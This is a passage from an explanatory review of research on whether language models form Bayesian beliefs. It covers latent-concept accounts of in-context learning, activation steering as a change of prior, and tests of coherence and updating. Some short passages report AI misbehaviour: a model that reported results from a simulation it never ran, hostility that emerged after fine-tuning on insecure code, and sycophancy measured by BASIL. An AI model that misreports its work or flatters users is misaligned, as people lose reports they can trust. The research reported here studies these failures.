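Xie and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, examples lead to the right concept. In their setting, each training document has one concept, which fixes the probabilities of moving from one hidden state to the next, and the hidden states produce the words. A prompt is a series of independent examples that share a concept, with a separator such as a line break between them. Such a prompt would be very unlikely as a training document. It jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", whereas a biography would go on to Einstein's occupation, and each jump can mislead a reader about which concept the text came from.

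The proof compares the right concept with every rival. Let *r* be the logarithm of the ratio between the prompt's probability under the rival and its probability under the right concept, divided by the number of examples *n*. The rival's weight relative to the right concept is then proportional to *e^{nr}*. If each example gives more information about the concept than the jump before it can obscure, *r* approaches a negative value and the rival's relative weight shrinks exponentially. With *r* = −0.5, for instance, ten examples multiply that weight by *e*^{−5}, or about 0.7 percent. As the number of examples grows, the most probable answer becomes the one that is most probable under the right concept. Longer examples help because they contain more information for each jump.

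The theorem describes an ideal predictor, since it assumes that the network has learned the distribution of its training text exactly and that the prompt's concept is among those that generated the training text. To test whether real networks approximate this ideal, Xie and colleagues trained small ones from scratch on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Both transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, became more accurate as the prompts included more and longer examples.

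They then removed parts of the set-up. A transformer trained on text from a single concept did not improve with more examples, and neither did one trained on text that contained every transition between tokens, but at random. The original transformer also failed on prompts from five new concepts. These failures fit the explanation well. A network trained on only one concept has nothing to infer, and Bayes' rule can never raise the probability of a concept whose prior is zero.

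The last failure could be a problem for applying the theory to large models, because people often ask them to do things that no training document does. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* that small transformers can generalise to new tasks if their training was varied enough. In one experiment, the network sees a sequence of balls drawn from an urn and has to predict the next one. A Bayesian who considers only the urns from training weighs each by how well it fits the draws so far. A Bayesian who allows for any mixture of balls predicts from the counts so far, with a small correction for the prior. Transformers trained on few urns behaved like the first Bayesian, and those trained on many behaved like the second. With intermediate numbers of urns, transformers that had behaved like the second Bayesian went back to behaving like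 the first after long training.

In both cases, a sum over latent concepts predicted the transformers' behaviour, but the two sums covered different sets of concepts. Nobody can write down the full set for a large language model, so testing the proposal on one requires a method that doesn't involve listing every concept.

### One concept against everything else

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, avoid the list by comparing one concept *c*, such as a particular persona, with its complement *c′*, which covers every alternative. Bayes' rule gives a posterior for each:

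$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid c)\,p(c)}{p(x)}, \qquad p(c' \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid c')\,p(c')}{p(x)}$$

Dividing the first equation by the second removes *p(x)*, the overall probability of the prompt, which would be very hard to calculate. Taking logarithms turns the remaining products into a sum:

$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

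Since *p(c′|x)* is 1 − *p(c|x)*, the left side is the log odds of the concept after the model has read the prompt. The first term on the right is the log odds before it, and the second is the evidence in the prompt. To turn log odds *L* back into a probability, one calculates

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-L}}$$

This function is S-shaped. It is almost flat when *L* is far below or far above 0 and steepest at *L* = 0, where the probability is one half. As the evidence grows steadily, behaviour can therefore stay almost unchanged for a long time and then change quickly.

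If the examples in a prompt are independent, the evidence from each one adds up. For instance, if people with a certain persona would give an answer 90 percent of the time and other people would give it 30 percent of the time, one such answer adds log 3, or about 1.1, to the log odds of that persona. Ten of them should add about 11.

### Examples and steering in one equation

Bigelow and colleagues make two changes to this scheme. They let evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples, and they add a term for steering. Their equation for the log odds is

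$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{1 - p(c \mid x)} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here *b* is the log odds of the concept with no examples and no steering. The prompt contains *N* examples, all of which fit the concept, and *γ* sets how much evidence they provide. The exponent contains *α*, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the evidence from each further example shrinks. If *α* were 0, the evidence would grow in proportion to *N*, as in the example with the independent answers. The steering strength is *m*, and *a* is how much one unit of steering changes the log odds.

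The slower growth comes from earlier measurements. Researchers had found that a model's surprise at the *n*th example in a prompt, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right label, falls roughly as *A*/*n^α* towards a floor. Adding up these amounts from the first example to the *N*th gives approximately

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{A}{n^{\alpha}} \approx \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha}$$

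and *γ* stands for *A*/(1 − *α*). Wurgaft and colleagues had earlier applied the same kind of discount to the evidence that a network gathers during training. The discount describes a regularity without explaining it. Perhaps later examples are partly redundant, because the first few have already shown what the pattern is, but the equation would fit equally well if there were some other cause. Someone who regards the examples as independent will also see any *α* above 0 as a departure from Bayes' rule.

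The steering term rests on an assumption about how networks store concepts. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the more an activation vector points that way, the more strongly the concept is present. A simple classifier could then read the log odds of concept *c* from an activation vector *v* as *w·v* plus a constant, with *w* pointing along the concept's direction *d*. If a researcher adds *m* times *d* to the activations, the log odds change by

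$$w\cdot(v + m\,d) - w\cdot v = m\,(w\cdot d)$$

This change is the same for every *v* and therefore for every prompt. In Bayes' rule, the prior is the term that does not depend on the text, so Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change of prior. One could also call the shift a fixed amount of extra evidence, since the arithmetic is the same. The argument for calling it a change of prior is that a happiness vector should make a model's output happier even when the prompt is sad.

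This interpretation also requires the researcher to keep adding the vector, which corresponds to the prior in the equation, while the model reads the evidence. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models read a record of coin tosses and steered them towards expecting more heads or more tails. In some models, adding the vector only at the last few positions of the record produced the same immediate prediction as real tosses would, but nothing in the text supported that prediction. Sixteen further tosses then removed most of the vector's effect in two models with about 8 billion weights. At most 12 percent of the effect remained in Llama-3.1-8B and 24 percent in Qwen3-8B, whereas over 40 percent of a difference produced by real tosses remained. A neutral passage about a town library left the steered prediction in place, so the new tosses must have removed the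 effect. In a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, the effect of a brief intervention lasted about as well as a belief based on tosses.

### A worked example

As a hypothetical example of how the terms combine, let *b* = −6, *γ* = 1 and *α* = 0.5. Without steering, the log odds are then −6 + √*N*. The table gives the belief in the concept without steering, and when steering adds 2 to the log odds or subtracts 2 from them.

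| Examples *N* | Evidence √*N* | No steering | Steering worth +2 | Steering worth −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 4 | 2 | 2% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 4 | 12% | 50% | 2% |
| 36 | 6 | 50% | 88% | 12% |
| 64 | 8 | 88% | 98% | 50% |
| 100 | 10 | 98% | 99.8% | 88% |

Without steering, the first 16 examples raise the belief from almost nothing to 12 percent, the next 20 raise it to 50 percent, and another 28 raise it to 88 percent. Because *α* is 0.5, doubling the evidence takes four times as many examples. Steering worth +2 moves the midpoint down by 20 examples, from 36 to 16, while steering worth −2 moves it up by 28, to 64. At 16 examples, steering worth +2 raises the belief from 12 to 50 percent, but at 100 examples it makes almost no visible difference.

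The midpoint, or crossover point, is the number of examples at which the log odds reach 0. Solving the equation for *N* gives

$$N^{*} = \left(-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

In the example this is 6² = 36 without steering and (6 − 2)² = 16 with steering that adds 2. The proposal is testable because the formula predicts where a model's behaviour should change.

### How well the equation fits

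Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, using five questionnaires about personality and outlook that earlier researchers had generated with a language model. Each has 1,000 questions asking whether the model would make a given statement, and the answer that fits the persona is "yes" for half of them. Three cover psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, which psychologists call the dark triad. The other two cover moral nihilism and the view that life has no meaning.

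Each prompt contained 0 to 128 questions with answers that matched the persona, followed by a new question. The researchers read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from the network's output. They computed the steering vector from average activations for answers that did and did not match the persona, and added it at the layer where it had the largest effect. For each persona and model, they averaged the results of 100 random prompts at every combination of 25 prompt lengths and 29 steering strengths. They fitted *a*, *b*, *γ* and *α* to these 725 averages.

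With enough questions in the prompt, the probability of the persona's answer rose along an S-shaped curve, as the equation predicts, and steering shifted the curve to the left or right. The researchers used cross-validation to test whether the equation, with its four fitted numbers, could predict results it had not been fitted to. They divided the steering strengths into ten groups, fitted the equation without one group, predicted that group's results, and repeated this for every group. Averaged over the five questionnaires, the correlation between predicted and observed probabilities was 0.98, and for the crossover points it was 0.97.

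Two other models of similar size gave nearly the same results. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the correlation was 0.98 for behaviour and 0.91 for crossover points, and in Gemma-2-9B both were 0.97. In the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the correlation for behaviour was 0.98, but the model began to answer like the persona after only a few examples. The equation fit less well, with a correlation of 0.87, for traits that models already tend to express, such as an interest in science or music.

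The latent concept can also be a rule for using labels. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B had to label sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative. The examples in the prompt rotated the three labels, so that each stood for one of the others. The model needed many more examples than it did for the personas, but the equation still predicted how often it would follow the new rule, with a correlation of 0.96.

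These are strong results for an equation with four adjustable numbers. They are better evidence for the shape of the curve and the effect of steering than for the equation's ability to predict how a model will treat a new concept. Every persona and every model needs its own four numbers, so the equation cannot predict how many examples an untested persona would require. The held-out results also came from the same prompt lengths as the rest, and mostly from steering strengths between those used in the fit. High correlations are also easy to get when much of the data lies close to 0 or 1, as it does here. The models adopted the personas after relatively few examples, which left long stretches of data near 1, and the researchers adjusted their fitting method to give those stretches less influence.

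Most definitions attribute a belief to a particular believer, such as an instance with its own text, and the equation has not yet been shown to describe a single believer. For each prompt length, Bigelow and colleagues predicted the mean of 100 prompts, and they say that the equation suits averages better than raw data. They compare this with findings that groups of people can behave optimally even when the individuals in them do not. A smooth average could hide individual prompts in which the probability jumps early, late or not at all.

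The equation also treats the probability of the persona's answer as the probability of the persona, which assumes that someone with the persona always gives that answer and everyone else never does. Suppose the persona gives it 95 percent of the time and others give it 20 percent of the time. An observed probability of 0.5 would then mean a posterior of only 0.4, because the earlier sum gives 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.5. The equation's predictions of behaviour would still hold, but they would imply a different belief.

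### Where steering fails and concepts multiply

For Llama-3.1-8B, steering followed the equation only at strengths between about −3 and 3 for the dark-triad questionnaires and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. With much stronger vectors, the probability of the persona's answer drifted towards one half, even after many examples. Steering had no clear effect on phi-4-mini, another small model. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that this model may represent the concepts non-linearly, that their method of computing vectors may have missed them, or that the model may not represent them. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found that a small Llama model's posteriors about a source of random numbers lie along curved surfaces in its activations, so steering in a straight line moves the activations off those surfaces.

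The main experiments used only one method of computing steering vectors and one concept at a time. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) went further on both points. They gave Llama-3.1-8B short stories and asked it after each sentence to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was. In one story, the happiness rating fell when the hero dropped into a hole, the sadness rating rose when he found frightened creatures trapped further down, and both reversed when he rescued them.

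Steering towards one emotion also changed the ratings for others. For example, steering towards sadness raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. The size of these side effects correlated at 0.65 with how close the emotions were in the model's own pattern of ratings. The equation for a single concept has no term for such effects. The method for computing vectors also mattered. Vectors computed from average activations worked when the researchers added them at one layer. Vectors taken from probes had no effect at one layer, because later layers corrected for them, but worked across seven layers.

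The study did not fit an equation to the evidence, because sentences in a story vary far more than questionnaire answers in how much evidence they provide. Its ratings also measure a posterior only indirectly, since a rating of 7 out of 10 for happiness may express certainty that the story is moderately happy, rather than a credence of 0.7 that it is happy.

When the only possibilities are one concept and its complement, a Bayesian needs only the current log odds to update on new evidence. With more concepts, a belief has to contain more. For a coin of unknown bias, every possible bias is a concept, and the current prediction is not enough. In an example from Li and colleagues, an observer who starts with no preference among the biases predicts heads with probability 0.5 after seeing either one head in two tosses or twenty in forty. If the next toss comes up heads, the prediction rises to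 0.6 in the first case but only to about 0.51 in the second. Two models that give the same answer may therefore hold different beliefs, and new evidence would show the difference.

### The source of a text and the state of the world

Suppose the equation assigns a model a belief of 88 percent in the psychopathic persona. This is the probability that the answers in the prompt come from that kind of speaker. It does not mean that the model believes manipulating people is harmless or believes itself to be a psychopath. Likewise, a model that has picked up the rotated labels predicts that good news will be labeled "negative" in this prompt, without necessarily changing its view of what the word means or which news is good.

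The flat-Earth case has the same structure. Once a user has asked for a flat-Earther, the posterior should put nearly all its weight on "a flat-Earther is speaking", which is an accurate belief about the text. What the model has learned about the Earth enters the sum through the other factor, *p(y|c)*, and need not change. If the speaker is a geography teacher, for example, the likely continuation says that the Earth is round.

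Marks and colleagues apply the same reasoning to changes in the weights. They view each training example as evidence about what "the Assistant", the character whose replies the model writes, is like. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to state that the United States has 38 states. Marks and colleagues explain this as a rise in the model's credence that the Assistant lives in the 19th century. If they are right, the false statement comes from a belief about the character and correct knowledge of history, since the country did have 38 states for part of that century.

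Marks and colleagues explain another result in the same way. Training a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests can lead it to express hostility towards people in unrelated conversations, but the same code does not have this effect if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. In Bayesian terms, a malicious programmer is much more likely than a helpful one to put security flaws into code for someone who did not ask for them. Both might do so on request, so the likelihood ratio is then close to 1 and the example is weak evidence about the character. This reasoning accounts for the contrast, though they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour personas can explain. They think it is reasonable to speak of the beliefs of a character in a story, but are more doubtful about speaking of the beliefs of the network that writes it.

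Some evidence suggests that models keep the two kinds of belief partly separate. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested Gemma 3 27B, mostly by giving it existing conversations as though it had taken part in them. In one of these, the model's character explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. After this conversation, the model's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78 percent to 0, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99 to 95 percent. A probe trained to separate factual from non-factual answers also reversed its classifications on the chakra questions but mostly kept them on general facts.

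In another conversation, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the probe's classifications flipped back and forth depending on which side the model was arguing. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, clearly presented as fiction, changed the classifications very little. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model was adapting to a role and that its knowledge had not fundamentally changed. The results for general facts support this. The results for the chakra questions are less clear, because the probe showed no sign of a separate record of the truth there, and the researchers did not test whether the activations it read influenced the answers.

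A belief about the source of a text is sometimes also a belief about the world. A patient's medical profile depends on whether the patient is ill, so the illness can be the latent concept, and the posterior is then an ordinary credence in a diagnosis. Testimony depends on both the speaker and the facts. Suppose someone writes that a museum is closed on Tuesdays, and the reader's prior credence that it is closed is 0.5. The reader thinks it 80 percent likely that the writer knows the opening hours and is honest, and 20 percent likely that the writer is making up an answer at random. The statement has a probability of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 if the museum is closed and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 if it is open, so the reader's credence that it is closed should rise to 0.9.

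The reader then learns that the writer was inventing answers for a party game. The reader's credence that the museum is closed on Tuesdays should go back to 0.5, but the reader should still expect the writer to give the same answer if asked again during the game. A model that only had to continue the writer's side of the conversation could predict that answer without any belief about the museum's hours. To find out whether the model has such a belief, a researcher would have to ask a question whose answer depends on the real hours, such as when a visitor who is not playing the game should go.

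## Whether models update as Bayes' rule requires

In the museum example, Bayes' rule required the reader's credence to rise to 0.9 and then return to exactly 0.5. Bigelow and colleagues' equation fits the average behaviour of several models well, but it does not show that a model's own probabilities change by the amounts the rule requires. Researchers have tested this directly, and the results depend heavily on the test method.

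### Three requirements

A Bayesian's credences must obey the axioms of probability. If exactly one of several possibilities will come true, the credences in them must add up to 1:

$$\sum_i p(H_i) = 1$$

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, give the example of an agent with a credence of 0.6 in one possibility and 0.5 in the only alternative. The agent should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the first possibility is true, and 50 cents for a similar ticket on the second. If it buys both, it pays $1.10 and gets back $1 whichever is true. A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is called a Dutch book. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures incoherence by the profit an opponent can guarantee per dollar staked. In this example the opponent earns 10 cents on two $1 tickets, so the measure is 0.05.

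Updates must also match the prior times the likelihood. For a hypothesis *H* and evidence *E*,

$$p(H \mid E) = \frac{p(E \mid H)\,p(H)}{p(E \mid H)\,p(H) + p(E \mid \text{not } H)\,p(\text{not } H)}$$

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.20 to a patient being ill, 0.90 to a positive test if the patient is ill, and 0.30 to a positive test if the patient is healthy. After a positive test, Bayes' rule requires its credence that the patient is ill to be 0.18/(0.18 + 0.24), or about 0.43. If the model answers 0.30, it has moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as it should in log odds.

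Finally, a Bayesian cannot expect its credence to drift. The average of its possible future credences, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, must equal its present credence:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,p_{n+1}(H) \mid \text{evidence so far}\,] = p_n(H)$$

The model in the example assigns probability 0.42 to a positive test. Its credence should move to 0.43 after a positive result and to about 0.03 after a negative one. Weighted by the probability of each result, these average to 0.20, its credence before the test. Statisticians call this equality the martingale property. If the model's credence would instead move to 0.50 or 0.10, the average is about 0.27. Its own probabilities would then imply, before anyone runs the test, that its credence will rise on average, even though a negative result is more likely.

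### Probabilities that do not fit together

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested the axioms on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models. They used 24 pairs of events, such as a random day in England being rainy and its being cold, and asked separately about each event and about their combinations. Every day that is rainy or cold is either rainy, or cold and not rainy, so coherent answers satisfy

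$$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0$$

None of the four models was fully coherent, though the larger ones came closer. The models' errors followed a pattern that psychologists had already found in people. The errors roughly cancelled in identities with as many added terms as subtracted ones, but the total came out above zero when there were more added terms, as here.

Zhu and Griffiths suggest that a Bayesian process could itself produce this pattern. Suppose someone judges a probability *θ* by imagining *N* cases and counting those in which the event happens, then combines the count with a prior that favours the middle of the scale. If *β* is the strength of that prior, the average answer is

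$$\frac{N\theta + \beta}{N + 2\beta}$$

With *N* = 8 and *β* = 1, underlying probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7 become answers of 0.5, 0.26 and 0.66. The underlying probabilities satisfy the identity, but the answers miss it by 0.10. Incoherent answers can come from a coherent underlying state, but they don't have to. A rival account, in which people add random noise to their counts, predicts the same qualitative pattern, and a model that answered 0.5 to everything would also produce it.

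These models are now several generations old. Filbry and colleagues ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B, using forecasting questions such as whether a Spider-Man film will score at least 95 percent on Rotten Tomatoes. For instance, a model's credence in a score of at least 95 percent should not exceed its credence in a score of at least 90 percent. When the researchers asked related questions in separate conversations, they could construct a Dutch book in more than half of the cases for almost every model and axiom. When they asked the questions in the same conversation, the rate fell to 10 percent for Gemini and to one case in 30 for Gemma.

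The answer again depends on whether we treat the weights or a single instance as the believer. The weights do not store one fixed set of credences that every instance reports, but a single instance can keep its answers consistent. This consistency is less impressive than it looks, because the model can read its earlier answers and choose a number that fits them. Counting violations also treats them all alike, even when the resulting Dutch book is worth only a tenth of a cent.

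*Latent Coherence* (October 2026) tests an idea more closely related to the latent-concept proposal. For example, if the probability of snow is 0.3, and a train will be late with probability 0.8 in snow and 0.1 otherwise, then the overall probability of a late train must be 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.31. It reports that this kind of coherence varied about 4.5-fold across seven frontier models. Persistent failures were specific to particular questions, were unrelated to how long the model reasoned, and indicated that the answer was wrong.

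The last finding is a practical reason to care about coherence, and Zhu and Griffiths cite a proof that provides a theoretical one: for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is closer to the truth. In the Dutch book example, changing 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.55 and 0.45 reduces the total squared error whichever possibility comes true.

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that a next-word predictor can never be perfectly coherent, because its outputs reflect the probabilities of words. If a model sometimes samples "60 percent" and sometimes "70 percent" for the same event, its answers about the event and its negation will not always add up to 100 percent. The argument rules out ideal rationality, which people also lack, but leaves open how close a model can come to it.

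### Prior times likelihood

To test the updating rule, a researcher needs the model's prior, its likelihoods and its posterior. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) takes all three from the probabilities that base models assign to text. In one example, the researchers prompt a model with "My favourite author is" and compare the probabilities of "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen". They then insert "I prefer reading social observers" and compare again. The change in log odds should equal the log of the likelihood ratio, which they calculate from the probability of the inserted sentence after each author's name.

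Over 6,460 such comparisons, the correlation between the expected and actual changes rose steadily with model size, from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B. But correlation doesn't measure how large the changes are, and every model updated too little. For Llama 3.1 8B, the actual change averaged about 0.46 of the expected change. Evidence that should multiply the odds by 10 would therefore multiply them by about 2.9, raising a credence of 50 percent to 74 percent instead of 91. In about a quarter of the comparisons, the model updated in the wrong direction.

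Imran and colleagues suspect, but are not sure, that the models under-updated because the evidence sentences were much less probable than the names of the candidate authors. They concede that the probability of a string of words may be a poor measure of a credence that guides action. A model may assign a low probability to "I prefer reading social observers" because it is an odd sentence, whoever the favourite author is. They tested only base models with fewer than 15 billion weights.

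Coin tosses avoid much of this problem because the likelihoods are known. Gupta, Corona and colleagues found in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) that models shown records of biased coin flips broadly followed Bayesian updates, and that most deviations came from poor priors. This is a much milder fault, because a Bayesian can start with a poor prior and still update it correctly.

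Updating correctly is harder over longer interactions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied Imran and colleagues' correlation to models in games with hidden information and found that their updating was roughly Bayesian but deteriorated as play went on. In *BayesBench*, Samanta (2026) tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion weights on evidence that arrived over several turns. Larger models were better at inferring the hidden variable, and their updates occasionally matched the exact posterior, but this did not reliably improve their predictions of the outcome they were asked about.

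Written reasoning makes a large difference to how closely models follow Bayes' rule. Filbry and colleagues had models play Twenty Questions about animals and compared the models' probabilities with those implied by the models' own judgments of how well each animal fitted each answer. For a second game, they invented eight classes of protein and told the model the prior and the exact statistics of every experiment. Without written reasoning, all five open-weight models strayed far from the Bayesian answer after a few observations. A Bayesian program that chose its own experiments ended with over 30 percentage points more probability on the right answer than the models did.

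With reasoning switched on, the three models that supported it computed the protein posteriors almost exactly, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions about animals. In a harder protein game with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a simulation but then reported results from one it had never run. When it could run Python code, it wrote the simulation and matched the Bayesian program.

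The protein result shows that the models can do Bayesian statistics, but not quite that their own beliefs are Bayesian. A student who does well in a probability exam may still misjudge evidence in everyday life. The animal game is better evidence because it used the model's own likelihoods.

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, also check a model's updates against the probabilities it states. They define an information processing gap, which measures how far the model's update deviates from the Bayesian one. According to Filbry and colleagues, they compute it over four fixed hypotheses, as the divergence between the model's posterior and the product of the priors and likelihoods the model stated. The gap is zero if the two agree. Chen and colleagues compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. Some gave nearly Bayesian updates, while others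 seemed to follow a learned heuristic.

The heuristic updates often did better on the task than exact updating, which helps only if the likelihoods are accurate. Suppose a model says that a symptom is nine times as likely in ill patients as in healthy ones, when it is really twice as likely. Starting from even odds, exact updating gives a 0.90 probability of illness, but the correct probability is 0.67. A model that goes only to 0.70 violates Bayes' rule but is nearly right. Chen and colleagues also conclude that the models' stated picture of the world is wrong. This suggests that the heuristic draws on something the stated likelihoods leave out.

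People fail this test as well. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared reported posteriors with those implied by each participant's own priors and likelihoods, in judgments about men and women. Two language models, one of them Claude, consistently reported posteriors that were too low, but their errors were much closer to zero than those of the human participants.

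### Predictable drift

Bayesian accounts of in-context learning usually treat the examples in a prompt as interchangeable, so that their order carries no information. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, derived a test for this case. After *n* observations, the model's prediction for the next one should equal its prediction for any later one:

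$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid z_{1:n})$$

Falck and colleagues use a drug trial to illustrate what Bayes' rule requires. A company has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to fill in the rest. Suppose the model gives patient 51 a 60 percent chance of recovery. If it first generates results for patients 51 to 99, its prediction for patient 100 should still be 60 percent on average, because the generated results add no information about the drug. If the average is 70 percent, the model's own output has shifted its prediction, which Falck and colleagues call an "introspective hallucination".

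They tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several GPT models up to GPT-4 on three kinds of artificial data, and compared each model with a reference Bayesian. After seeing 50 yes-or-no observations, most models passed when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three underlying probabilities. Failures were more frequent when the models generated 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on the third kind of data, which was written as patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

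Falck and colleagues tried to be lenient. They kept the runs short and removed outliers, because a model with a 1 percent chance of straying at each step will stray at least once in 63 percent of 100-step runs. They still concluded that the results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

That conclusion depends on treating the observations as interchangeable. A network that predicts one token at a time also assigns a probability to every complete sequence, and those probabilities can be coherent even if the prediction for patient 100 differs from the one for patient 51. A Bayesian who suspected that the drug was wearing off would also make different predictions for the two patients. The drift shows that the models did not treat the observations as interchangeable, although they should have, given how the researchers produced the data. It rules out the simple account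 in which a fixed concept generates independent examples, but not every account with latent concepts.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) replied with more ordinary material. They had Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with the earlier answers in view. In their main illustration, the average probabilities drifted for about five answers and then settled. Most of the drift disappeared when they started the list with a few answers the model had given independently, or when they fine-tuned the model to make its early predictions match its later ones.

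Kim and colleagues take the probabilities a model settles on to be its true belief, which it cannot reach immediately. Their accuracy figures make this doubtful. On a test of common sense, Llama was right 78 percent of the time when asked once, but only 50 percent when they used the answers from long unassisted runs. When the runs started with five independent answers, accuracy returned to 78 percent. The model may have settled into a pattern set by its first few answers, in which case the lack of drift reflects the list of earlier answers rather than a belief. Kim and colleagues accept that a steady prediction can be badly calibrated, and in their results fine-tuning improved calibration on some tests and worsened it on others.

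### Three uses of a Bayesian formula

Much of this dispute repeats an earlier one about people. In 2011 the psychologists Matt Jones and Bradley Love published a critique of Bayesian models of the mind in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. They objected to explaining behaviour as the best response to some assumed problem without studying the processes that produce it. They also argued that a modeller with enough freedom to choose the prior can make almost any behaviour look optimal. Prominent Bayesians replied in the commentaries that hardly anyone held the view under attack. They said they used the mathematics to describe the problem the mind solves, not to claim that the mind solves it by multiplying probabilities. Critics continued to point out that Bayesian papers often read as though they made that claim.

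A formula can describe behaviour, describe the computation that produces it, or set a standard for it. Evidence that the formula fails at one of these may not show that it fails at the others.

To serve as a description, Bigelow and colleagues' equation only has to predict what models do, and it does this well on average. But a model's answers can follow Bayes' rule on average even when no single answer does. Suppose the correct posterior is 0.6, and a model answers 0.5 when it reads two reports in one order and 0.7 when it reads them in the other. Both answers are wrong, but their average over the two orders is correct. Leon Chlon and colleagues found that models are Bayesian in roughly this sense.

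A good fit is also weak evidence about a model's computation. Cui and Yu (2024), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, examined a method that infers a model's prior from a chain of its sampled answers. Under some conditions the models gave nearly the same answer every time, and the method could still return a "false prior" that did not correspond to anything in the models. Jones and Love's complaint thus applies to language models too.

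Linlu Qiu and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can improve Bayesian updating, but this does not establish that the model updates as Bayes' rule requires. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) found that probes could read priors and posteriors from the middle layers of fine-tuned models onwards. But the accuracy of those decoded beliefs did not predict how close the model's choices came to the Bayesian ones, so probing could not establish that the model used the beliefs at all.

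Bayes' rule can serve as a standard for judging a model whether or not anything in the model resembles a prior. *BASIL* (2025) defines a model's beliefs as the probabilities it states and tests whether they change as the rule requires when a prompt contains new evidence. It does this to measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user too readily. A user's opinion is often some evidence, so a model should sometimes move towards it, but a model that moves further than the rule allows has made a mistake.

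### How much departure is too much

Having beliefs cannot require following Bayes' rule exactly, because nobody does. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the probabilities probes read from several models were rarely exactly coherent, but that modest adjustments would usually have made them so. Smolin and Wilder likewise could predict most of a capable model's decisions from a single credence, despite the incoherence that others had reported.

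Whether a model's error is regular matters more than how large it is. In the earlier example, a patient has a 20 percent chance of illness, and a positive test should raise the credence to 0.43. One model always moves half as far as it should in log odds, and answers 0.30. Another answers 0.13 or 0.73 equally often, for no reason that anyone can find. Although only the second model is right on average, an observer who knows the first model's prior and its habit can predict its answers after this test and the next one. The first model has a belief that changes too little in response to evidence. Knowing the second model's prior barely helps the observer predict any particular answer after the test.

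Even if a system departs from Bayes' rule, "belief" can still name a state that sums up the evidence so far and changes predictably, in both direction and amount, with new evidence. The word stops being useful when irrelevant changes, such as the order of the reports or the phrasing of the question, move the answer as much as strong evidence does. Imran and colleagues' models were close to that point, since they updated in the wrong direction a quarter of the time, but reasoning models on short problems are far from it.

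How much error is tolerable before that point depends on what the belief is used for. A bet that wins 4 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 if not is worth taking at any credence above 0.2, so the sluggish model would rightly accept it. If the bet won only 2 points, it would be worth taking at any credence above one third. The model would decline that bet, although its own prior and likelihoods imply that it should accept.

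## Looking for beliefs in a model's activations

Answers alone are enough to distinguish the sluggish model from the erratic one. But they would not expose a model that lies consistently, and they don't show what in the network represents a credence. Researchers have therefore searched models' activations for two kinds of pattern. The first is a marker of truth, which differs between statements the model treats as true and statements it treats as false. The second is an encoded posterior, which represents a whole probability distribution and changes as the model reads new evidence.

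### Training a truth probe

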